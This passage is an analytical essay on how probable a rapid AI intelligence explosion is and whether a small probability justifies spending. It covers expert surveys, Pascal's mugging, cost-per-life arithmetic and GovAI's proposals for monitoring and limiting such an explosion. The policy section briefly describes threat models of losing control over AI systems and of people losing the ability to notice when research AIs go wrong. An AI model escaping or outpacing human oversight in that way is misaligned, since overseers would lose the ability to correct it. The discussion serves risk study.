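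In the 2023 survey, respondents' median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the next round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median for the general extinction question had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042. None of these questions specified an explosion, so a respondent who gave 10 per cent might have been thinking of AI that took decades to become dangerous.

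In METR's pilot, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5 per cent for every event, while the experts' was above 18 per cent. Both groups raised their forecasts when asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or ten times faster, but the gap remained.

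Survey answers are weak evidence about any of these probabilities. Grace and colleagues note that experts on a subject are often poor forecasters and that small changes in wording can have large effects. In an extreme example they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of other improbable events. The choice of respondents also matters. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who answer surveys about human-level AI probably already think it an important subject. On the other hand, Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

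### When a tiny estimate depends on an argument

Some sceptics might dismiss the surveys and say that the strong claim has a probability of one in a million, or zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it. If an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, that is the probability if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the cases where the argument is wrong:

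P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it were. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000. That is about 500 times the original estimate of one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

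Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. It used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed.

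Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis after the collider had been running for five years. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, but people had relied on the original estimate without knowing that its reasoning was unsound.

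The same reasoning applies to arguments that an AI explosion is impossible, such as the argument that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cap the speed of research. Whitfill and Wu's two models produced opposite results on this, so the argument has far more than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Even if it is wrong, the strong claim still needs several other things to be true, but this argument alone cannot justify putting the claim's probability as low as one in a million.

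The correction matters less for estimates that are not tiny, and it can go in either direction. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the earlier estimate of 1.1 per cent rests on a bad model. If the correct figure in that case were 5 per cent, the total would rise to about 1.5 per cent. If it were 0.1 per cent, the total would fall to about 1 per cent.

### Does this inflate every far-fetched risk?

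Ord and colleagues answer the objection that, if every argument for safety might be flawed, any silly fear seems to become a serious risk. For example, nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out when someone decides what to do.

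This answers the practical worry but doesn't explain what probability to assign. More importantly, the result depends on how high the risk is if the argument fails. In the example above, that risk was 5 per cent. If it were one in 100,000, the total risk would be only about 9 per cent higher than the original one in a million. A flaw in an argument against a risk is not evidence for the risk, so people have to return to what they had reason to believe without the argument.

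There is almost no independent evidence for the claim about a pencil. There is some for an intelligence explosion, including estimates of r on both sides of the threshold and growing automation at AI companies. There is much less for near-unbounded growth in weeks, and 5 per cent would be a high probability for it even if one of the arguments against it failed.

Several independent arguments can also make a low estimate more secure. If three each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in 1,000. Sceptics can point to diminishing returns, limited computing and long training runs, but these obstacles are not fully independent. A new kind of AI that learned from far less data might shorten training and reduce the computing needed for experiments, removing two of the obstacles at once.

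### Extraordinary claims and past feedback loops

Sceptics also argue that the claim should start with a low probability, because near-unbounded growth in weeks would be unlike anything in the history of technology. It therefore needs unusually strong evidence. If its starting probability is one in 1,000, evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises that probability only to about 1 per cent. Current evidence, such as the twofold acceleration at Anthropic, is probably weaker than that, because a one-off boost to research could also explain it.

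*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, bases the low starting probability on a reference class, a group of similar past cases. Companies invest profits in research that brings in more profits, but none has taken over the world economy. Teachers teach future teachers, and better chips run the software that designs new chips, but neither process has got out of control. According to the essay, no feedback process in the Earth's history has grown without limit, though AI could be the first.

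The more past loops count as similar cases, the lower the probability this supports. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has not happened in n similar trials has a probability of 1/(n+2) of happening in the next one. Four past loops would give 17 per cent, 98 would give 1 per cent and 998 would give 0.1 per cent. There is no agreed way to count these loops, and it is unclear how similar teaching is to AI research.

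The answer also depends on which past cases AI is compared with. Hanson pointed out that world economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so large accelerations have precedents. A nuclear chain reaction grows by many orders of magnitude in about a millionth of a second. It stops when the bomb blows itself apart, but that limit comes too late to prevent a great deal of damage. Past cases are therefore good evidence that AI progress would eventually reach a limit, but poor evidence about how far away that limit is.

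GovAI suggests that AI may differ from earlier loops because better chips help with only part of designing new ones, whereas AI systems could take over a growing share of all the work of AI research. This weakens the comparison, but it remains relevant because experiments and training would still take time. The reference class seems to justify starting with a probability well below 50%, but not as low as one in a million.

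### Using a range

With so little agreement on the inputs, a single figure such as 1.1 per cent looks more precise than it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. One way to show the uncertainty is to give an imprecise probability, a range of values that the evidence does not exclude.

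| Part of the claim | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation | 70 per cent | 90 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Self-sustaining loop | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Many orders of magnitude | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Weeks | 2 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Product | 0.03 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

The highest product is about 200 times the lowest, although none of the individual ranges looks absurd. Both ends are less plausible than the middle, because each requires all four values to be at the same extreme. The ends of a range still need reasons, just as a single number does, and a range from 0 to 100 per cent would be useless.

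Pretraining still takes months, so the lower part of the range for the chance of growth within weeks is more plausible. If that chance is between 2 and 5 per cent and the other values stay in the middle of their ranges, the product is between about 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. The full range for weeks also adds more uncertainty than any other, because its upper end is ten times its lower end, compared with less than one and a half times for automation. Better data on how quickly companies can shorten training runs would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better forecast of whether AI research will be automated.

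## The argument that a small probability is enough

On the middle values above, near-unbounded growth within weeks has a probability of about 1 per cent, and there are reasons to put it lower. Some people would conclude that they can ignore it. Others think that even 1 per cent justifies spending money and preparing laws now. Their argument has five premises:

1. There is a real chance of such growth, even if it is small.
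2. If it ended in catastrophe, the loss would be vast and irreversible.
3. Action now would make that catastrophe less likely.
4. The reduction in risk is worth more than it costs.
5. People and governments should choose the option with the highest expected value.

The probability of such growth and the harm it could do, the focus of most public discussion, are reasons to act only if action would help. If astronomers found that the Sun was about to explode, the probability and the stakes would both be enormous, but no spending would be worthwhile. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom counted a risk as more serious if people can make it much more or less probable. Whether reducing the risk is worth the cost is a quantitative question, but the premise about expected value is a philosophical claim, and philosophers dispute it when probabilities are tiny.

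### Why people argue this way

The argument is popular partly because people who reject nearly every forecast of an explosion can still accept the conclusion. The economist Charles Jones, whose growth equation appears above, told Gilson (2026) that people don't need to think a disaster is 90 per cent likely to want to do something about it. In his view, a 1 per cent chance already justifies economically large measures.

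Acting on a small probability is also similar to how people already treat other risks. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely prevent, reduce or insure against risks of one in a million.

Sprinklers and fire doors are a closer comparison than insurance, because insurance pays out after a loss and nobody would be left to collect after extinction. Safety engineers know roughly how often fires start and how well sprinklers work, because there have been many fires. There are no such records for an intelligence explosion, so people have to rely on judgement to estimate both the size of the risk and the effect of any precaution.

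### A worked case

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an explosion as extreme as the strong claim describes, and a 10 per cent chance that such an explosion would kill everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million expected deaths. If a programme costing $1 billion removed a thousandth of this risk, it would save 8,000 expected lives, at $125,000 each. In general:

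cost per life = C ÷ (p × q × f × N)

C is the cost of the programme, p is the probability of the explosion, q is the probability that the explosion kills everyone, f is the share of the risk that the programme removes, and N is the number of people alive. The table changes one figure at a time. The range for p comes from the previous section, and the other ranges are illustrations.

| Figure changed | Less favourable value | Cost per life | More favourable value | Cost per life |
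| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the explosion (1 per cent) | 0.03 per cent | $4.2 million | 5.7 per cent | $22,000 |
| Chance that it kills everyone (10 per cent) | 1 per cent | $1.25 million | 50 per cent | $25,000 |
| Cost of the programme ($1 billion) | $10 billion | $1.25 million | $100 million | $12,500 |
| Share of the risk removed (a thousandth) | a millionth | $125 million | a hundredth | $12,500 |

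Halving any of the three probabilities and shares doubles the cost per life, so all three matter equally in the arithmetic. However, people know more about some of the figures than others. A government can set the programme's budget, and there is some evidence about the probability of an explosion, but there is hardly any evidence about how much of the risk a billion dollars would remove. That share has the widest range in the table and is the only figure that could be zero or negative.

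American government agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The programme in the example costs an eightieth of that per life saved, so it would still pass if it removed only one 80,000th of the risk. If an agency counted only the 330 million people in the United States, the cost would be about $3 million per life saved, and the programme would still pass. But if p, q and f all had their less favourable values, the cost would be about $42 billion per life saved.

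Passing this test doesn't make the programme the best use of the money, since other programmes might save lives more cheaply. But the example includes only the risk from near-unbounded growth in weeks. If the programme also removed a thousandth of the risk from slower kinds of AI progress, and the total risk of extinction from AI was 5 per cent, the cost would fall to $2,500 per life. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from reducing the risk from slower progress.

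### Counting only people now alive

The $10 million figure comes from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from surveys, purchases such as smoke alarms, and the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

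Jones (2025) applies a value of $10 million per life to AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans limited their activity in response, and the country lost nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP. He doesn't claim this was the right amount, but the response shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of that size.

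What a country should spend also depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's main case, AI poses a one-off extinction risk of 1 per cent after ten years. Even unlimited spending could remove only half of it, and each full year's worth of GDP halves whatever part of that half is left:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^X

X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The table shows how much Jones calculates the country should spend each year of the decade. The figures exclude benefits to future generations unless stated.

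| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Main case | 15.8 per cent |
| Risk of 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 per cent |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 per cent |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3 per cent |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 per cent |

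He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including extinction risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of annual spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the main case, lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. Jones seems to weigh ten years of lost consumption as if it were one year's, which makes the spending look far cheaper than it is. If this is a mistake, it does not affect the simpler point that removing a 1 per cent risk completely would be worth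 about $100,000 per person, but it does make the results weak support for spending 8 or 16 per cent of GDP.

Jones also notes that the best amount to spend falls to zero if the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent and the other values stay the same. The worked case used the same risk, yet a billion dollars looked well worth spending. The results differ mainly because the first billion is assumed to remove only about 1/90,000 of the risk in Jones's main case, compared with 1/1,000 in the worked case. The first billion might well do better than Jones assumes, because people can fund the most promising work first, but nobody has measured how much of the risk it would remove.

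In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a specific set of measures instead of a general spending level. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next century (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. This gives an average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

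Their measures include research on AI safety, better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases and steps to prevent nuclear war. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
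- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected American lives.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is therefore well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth about $517 billion. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

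The 0.1-point reduction is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that differ in everything we are uncertain about, and they claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. On their most cautious assumptions, a reduction of about 0.06 points would be enough to break even, so the result would hold even if their estimate were somewhat too high.

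Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics and at most about $10 billion to AI, so the result for the whole set does not show that the AI measures are worthwhile by themselves. At the same cautious values, though, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. That is a small fraction of Ord's estimate of AI risk, which covers much more than a sudden explosion.

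### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people that could be. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at once. On these figures, every second of delay in settling it prevents more than ten trillion potential lives.

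Bostrom argued that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should focus on safety rather than on developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because 1 per cent of even a billion-year future is 10 million years.

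In 2013 he argued that, even on his most conservative assumptions, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. This implies at least 10^16 future lives. On that estimate, the billion-dollar programme in the worked case, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, saves an expected 10 billion lives at ten cents each. It would still meet the standard of $10 million per life if it lowered the probability by only one in 100 trillion.

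A result like that would hold under almost any degree of uncertainty about the strong claim. Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason not to base government policy on the argument. It assumes that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, which many people reject. It would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation. They think no democratic government could keep such a policy.

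They also think governments could get most of the benefit without it. The best ways of preventing extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and additional measures tend to achieve less. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either probability lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other lowers it by only another 0.25.

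Whether future people count can also change what someone should want from AI policy. Bostrom considered the view that only people who are alive now or will exist anyway matter. On this view, extinction would cut perhaps 40 years from the average life, a huge loss but comparable to those from poverty and disease. People who hold this view would also have a reason to want faster progress, since new technology might save people who would otherwise die of old age. Jones found in earlier work that if AI lowers mortality, people may be willing to accept fairly large risks to get it. The argument for slowing AI down is therefore much stronger if future generations count, while the argument for cheap safety research doesn't depend on whether they do.

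### When waiting for proof is too late

Governments often deal with an uncertain risk by waiting for more evidence. This works if the danger develops slowly. Suppose it takes two years to set up a system for inspecting AI companies. If automated research took ten years to produce superintelligence, a government could watch for five years, set up the system and still have three years left. If the change took eight weeks, the government would have to start setting up the system almost two years before anyone could see the change begin.

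The early evidence might also be ambiguous, because the first few doublings look similar whether progress is accelerating or slowing down. If it is accelerating, most of the growth could be over by the time the difference is obvious. Waiting for proof of an explosion may therefore leave no time to act.

The same reasoning applies to changes that take months, because few governments can pass and enforce a law that quickly, so it does not depend on the least probable part of the strong claim. The argument is weaker if there are years of warning first, as Christiano expects, because governments could then put off some of the work.

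The need to prepare early also doesn't affect whether the danger is real. A collision with an undiscovered comet would leave no time to prepare either, but that alone doesn't determine how much to spend on comets. Needing to prepare early is also a better argument for some measures than for others. Writing an emergency plan, training inspectors and building the means to pause a dangerous experiment all have to happen in advance, but pausing the experiment can sometimes wait until there is a warning.

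### What Chan and his co-authors propose

The leading current case for early action is GovAI's September 2026 paper by Chan and his co-authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that the stakes are high and that preparations must be made in advance because progress would be too fast for normal policymaking. They give no numerical probability of an explosion and do not calculate an expected loss.

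Like Ord, they worry that society could not keep up and that a modest lead could become decisive, which might leave rivals, courts and legislatures unable to restrain whoever held it. They add that threats might develop faster than defences. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Humans might also lose the opportunities and expertise to notice when AI systems doing research go wrong.

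GovAI recommends that policymakers do three things:

- Find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide research spending. Independent auditors could work inside the companies.
- Develop ways to steer and limit an explosion. Options include safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on growth in capabilities, the ability to shut down risky experiments, and international agreements with the tools to verify them.
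- Prepare society for the effects. This includes emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and loss of control over AI, as well as safeguards against unlawful use of AI by governments.

The reporting rules are the easiest to justify when the probability is small. They should cost little compared with what companies spend on AI, and they would provide some of the data needed to estimate r and the strength of the bottlenecks. That data would be useful even if it showed that an explosion was very unlikely. Emergency plans for pandemics and cyberattacks would also be useful without an explosion. A speed limit is harder to justify, because if the danger is not real, society gives up some of the benefits of AI and gets little in return.

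Critics can object that early measures may be useless or even harmful. Rules designed for today's systems may not suit the systems that eventually cause trouble. Chan and his co-authors warn that a government could abuse its new powers, for example by slowing research at every company except one it favours. They also accept that delay has a downside, since faster AI progress might bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Competition is another danger, because a rule that applied only to the more careful companies could leave a less careful one in the lead. Jones described to Gilson how each AI company can reason that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, and that the company itself might be safer than its rivals.

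The calculation of expected value should include these possibilities. Suppose the billion-dollar programme has a 60 per cent chance of removing a thousandth of the risk and a 40 per cent chance of adding a thousandth. The expected reduction is a fifth of a thousandth, which saves 1,600 expected lives instead of 8,000, at $625,000 each. If help and harm are equally likely, the programme saves no expected lives. If harm is more likely, the programme is expected to cause deaths, and the bigger the disaster, the more deaths it is expected to cause. High stakes are therefore a reason to find out which measures work rather than to adopt any measure proposed.

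### The chance of making a difference

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that what matters is the probability that a particular action prevents an AI disaster. People who work on AI safety sometimes hear that they are chasing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Thornley thinks they miss the point when they reply that the probability of a disaster is not tiny.

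He illustrates this with a story. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he will make it land heads if you give him your wallet. The chance that everyone goes to hell is 50 per cent, but the chance that handing over your wallet would change the result is almost zero, however serious the original risk is.

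The worked case involves several different probabilities of this kind.

| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The explosion happens | 1 in 100 |
| The explosion happens and kills everyone | 1 in 1,000 |
| The $1 billion programme prevents this | 1 in 1 million |
| A $1,000 donation to the programme prevents this | 1 in 1 trillion |

The last figure assumes that each dollar contributes equally. The programme and the donation both cost $125,000 per expected life saved, so someone who follows expected value will judge them equally worthwhile. But the programme will almost certainly save nobody, and has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone. Citing the probability of the danger, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, makes success seem much more likely than it is for the person who has to decide.

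Thornley still thinks individuals have a high enough chance of making a difference. He argues that the outcome is unsettled and that most people are at most about four personal connections away from the presidents and company heads who will make the main decisions. But being connected to powerful people is not the same as influencing them, and influence can do harm as well as good. A commenter on Thornley's essay at LessWrong gives a different reason, that many small actions can add up to a significant change. A million people who each gave $1,000 would pay for the whole programme, and their combined chance of preventing the disaster would be one in a million instead of one in a trillion.

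## Whether this is a case of Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes compare concern about a small chance of near-unbounded AI growth to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone who follows expected value hands money to an obvious fraud. Giving away $1,000 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everyone seems unwise, even if the arithmetic favours it. The comparison is fair only if the argument about AI fails for the same reason as the mugger's.

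### The mugger's offer

In the original version, by Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. Each extra arrow in this notation repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.

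The number in the threat, with four arrows, is far larger again.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. One formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more probable, halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. A world with a magical mugger takes many bits to describe, so it is very improbable, but making the number of victims gigantic may add only a few more. If going from 3^^3 to 3^^^3 victims adds 10 bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than the universe has atoms. The mugger can therefore name a number large enough to outweigh the listener's doubts, however strong they are.

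*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a conversation between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back much more money the next day. Raising the offer doesn't help him, because Pascal sees perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times what he hands over, but a much smaller chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can provide any finite number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected gain of 100 days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, leaving a net gain of 99, so he hands over the wallet.

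Pascal's mistake is to assign the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. When they were discussing money, he doubted larger offers more. Once he has fixed the probability, the mugger only has to name a large enough number. The choice is absurd because the mugger can raise the payoff without providing any evidence, and Pascal's probability doesn't fall fast enough to compensate. Neither a small probability nor an enormous payoff is absurd by itself.

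Yudkowsky later complained, in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), that Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the problem. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10^18, so a promise of 10^18 happy days would not tempt him. The problem needs numbers more like a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. It also arises without a mugger, because someone who tries to consider every possible hypothesis has to add up payoffs that grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and the sum for an action's expected value never converges.

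Near-unbounded growth would not create the near-unbounded stakes that a Pascal's mugging relies on. However much an AI system improved, it could kill no more than everyone now alive. Counting future generations as part of the loss makes the stakes much larger, but physics still limits them. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary reasoning about probability and value works for numbers up to about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms within range of our telescopes.

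### Pascal's wager

Pascal's mugging takes its name from an argument in Pascal's *Pensées* (1670). If God rewards believers with eternal happiness, the reward is infinite. Any chance that God exists then gives belief an infinite expected value, which exceeds the value of any finite pleasure.

A common reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people for believing in another. Both sides then have infinite payoffs, and expected value no longer favours belief. This reply doesn't work against the mugger, whose payoffs are finite. The possible outcomes would cancel out only if paying him were almost exactly as likely to kill a vast number of people as to save them. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect such a balance, since the mugger's own statement is slight evidence that paying him would save them.

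In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2020) considers a version of Pascal's wager in which human extinction might be an infinite loss, so any plausible risk of it would outweigh every finite benefit of building AI. The word "plausible" is meant to exclude fears such as the one in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

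But extinction is an infinite loss only if the future has infinite value, and even Bostrom's estimates of future lives are finite. Treating the loss as infinite also makes it impossible to set priorities, because a programme that removed half the risk would have the same infinite expected value as one that removed a trillionth of it.

### How small the probabilities are

People who dismiss AI risk may think its probability is negligible, or that we should ignore the risk even if its probability is not negligible. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* criticizes philosophers for often failing to say which they mean. The difference matters here because the probabilities in this debate range over many orders of magnitude.

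| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Near-unbounded growth within weeks, on the middle values above | 1 in 100 |
| Extinction by that route, in the worked case | 1 in 1,000 |
| A fatal crash caused by engine failure, per airline flight | less than 1 in 1 million |
| The impact of a "planet killer" asteroid, per century | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

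The figures for aircraft and asteroids are rough estimates by Gregory Lewis, who wrote the forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight. Airliners can land with one engine out, and pilots practise this in simulators, although most will never need to do it. Nobody considers this training a case of Pascal's mugging. Lewis argues that ordinary reasoning about risk applies to probabilities of one in a million or above. He leaves open whether different reasoning applies to much smaller ones, such as one in 10^60.

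A 1 per cent chance of an explosion is 10,000 times Lewis's threshold of one in a million. But as Thornley argued, the relevant figure is the chance that an action makes a difference. For the billion-dollar programme in the worked case, that chance is right at the threshold, and for the $1,000 donation it is far below. Lewis's examples help justify the donation too. A pilot who skips one briefing will almost certainly not crash as a result, but flying is safe because nearly all pilots take their briefings seriously.

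As with fire safety, though, the figures for flying come from long records, while the figure for the AI programme was an illustration. A one-in-a-trillion chance calculated from good records could be a better reason to act than a guess of one in a million.

### Why Yudkowsky rejects the argument

Although Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning about AI, he rejects the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify work on AI risk, and he thinks the work doesn't need that defence. In *Pascal's Muggle* he argues that people who live just before an intelligence explosion should expect to find many opportunities with a reasonable chance of affecting the whole future. If a project has only a tiny chance of doing so, there is probably a better use for the money.

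He also thinks the defence makes people reason badly. If any probability were high enough to justify a project, its supporters could ignore arguments that the probability is low, and they would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

Yudkowsky doesn't apply the Pascal's mugging criticism to small contributions to a large project. Even when the project has a good chance of success, each extra dollar adds only a tiny amount to that chance. He would call the reasoning Pascalian only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success.

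His reply assumes that some opportunities have a reasonable chance of success, which is an empirical question. That assumption is easier to defend for AI risk in general than for the strong claim. Most of GovAI's proposals would help whether an explosion took a year or weeks, so their supporters can rely on the slower, more probable case. A measure that was useful only if growth took weeks would have to compete with these proposals for money, and would usually lose.

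### Ignoring small probabilities

Other philosophers have tried to change the rule that makes Pascal pay the mugger. The simplest change is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) names Smith and Monton as recent defenders.

Suppose someone ignores any probability below one in a billion. They will refuse the mugger, take a 1 per cent chance of an explosion seriously and support the programme with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. But if a million such people each consider giving $1,000 to that programme, each will ignore the one-in-a-trillion chance that their own donation matters. The programme will get nothing, although they all think it worthwhile. Dividing a risk over time causes the same problem. A 1 per cent risk per century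 is about one in 5 billion per minute, so someone deciding minute by minute would always ignore it.

Beckstead and Thomas add that almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. They suggest that a better version of the rule would ignore only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability, except to break ties.

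Applied to the argument about AI, this version of the rule would not let us ignore extinction if its total risk is 5 per cent. Any action that changes that risk would then count in full, even if the change is only one in a trillion. The rule would also fail to protect anyone from the stranger in Thornley's story, who offers to fix God's coin. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, so the tiny change that the stranger promises would count too.

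### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

Limiting how good or bad any outcome can be would also stop the mugger. If nothing can be worse than the loss of 80 billion lives, or ten times the present population, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Under that limit, a billion-dollar programme would still meet the standard of $10 million per life if it had a one-in-800-million chance of preventing extinction. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives and no limit, a chance of one in 100 trillion was enough.

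A limit on value makes people extremely cautious when they are close to it. Suppose a world with n good lives has a value of 1 − 1/n², which never exceeds 1, and an empty world has a value of 0. A world that is certain to have ten people has a value of 0.99. A 90 per cent chance of trillions of people, with a 10 per cent chance of nobody, has an expected value of about 0.9. Someone with these values would therefore choose the world with ten people. With a higher limit, the same problem would arise at larger populations.

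Beckstead and Thomas also point out that if distant galaxies already contain enough happy people, the total value of the universe may be close to the limit, and saving everyone on Earth would add almost nothing. Yet what happens in those galaxies seems irrelevant to whether we should prevent a disaster here. They also doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can be, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

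### Doubting claims of vast influence

Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the larger that number is, the less likely you should think it, before any evidence, that you are in that position. If the mugger names ten times as many victims, his threat becomes ten times less probable, and the expected value of paying him stays the same.

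*Pascal's Muggle* describes a drawback of this rule. The mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and a listener who follows the rule still refuses to believe that five dollars could save a googolplex of people. If the starting probability is one in a googolplex, no evidence that a human could take in during a lifetime would be enough. The listener would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that we could have that many descendants. Yudkowsky knew of no better approach than combining Hanson's penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, but he described the problem as wide open.

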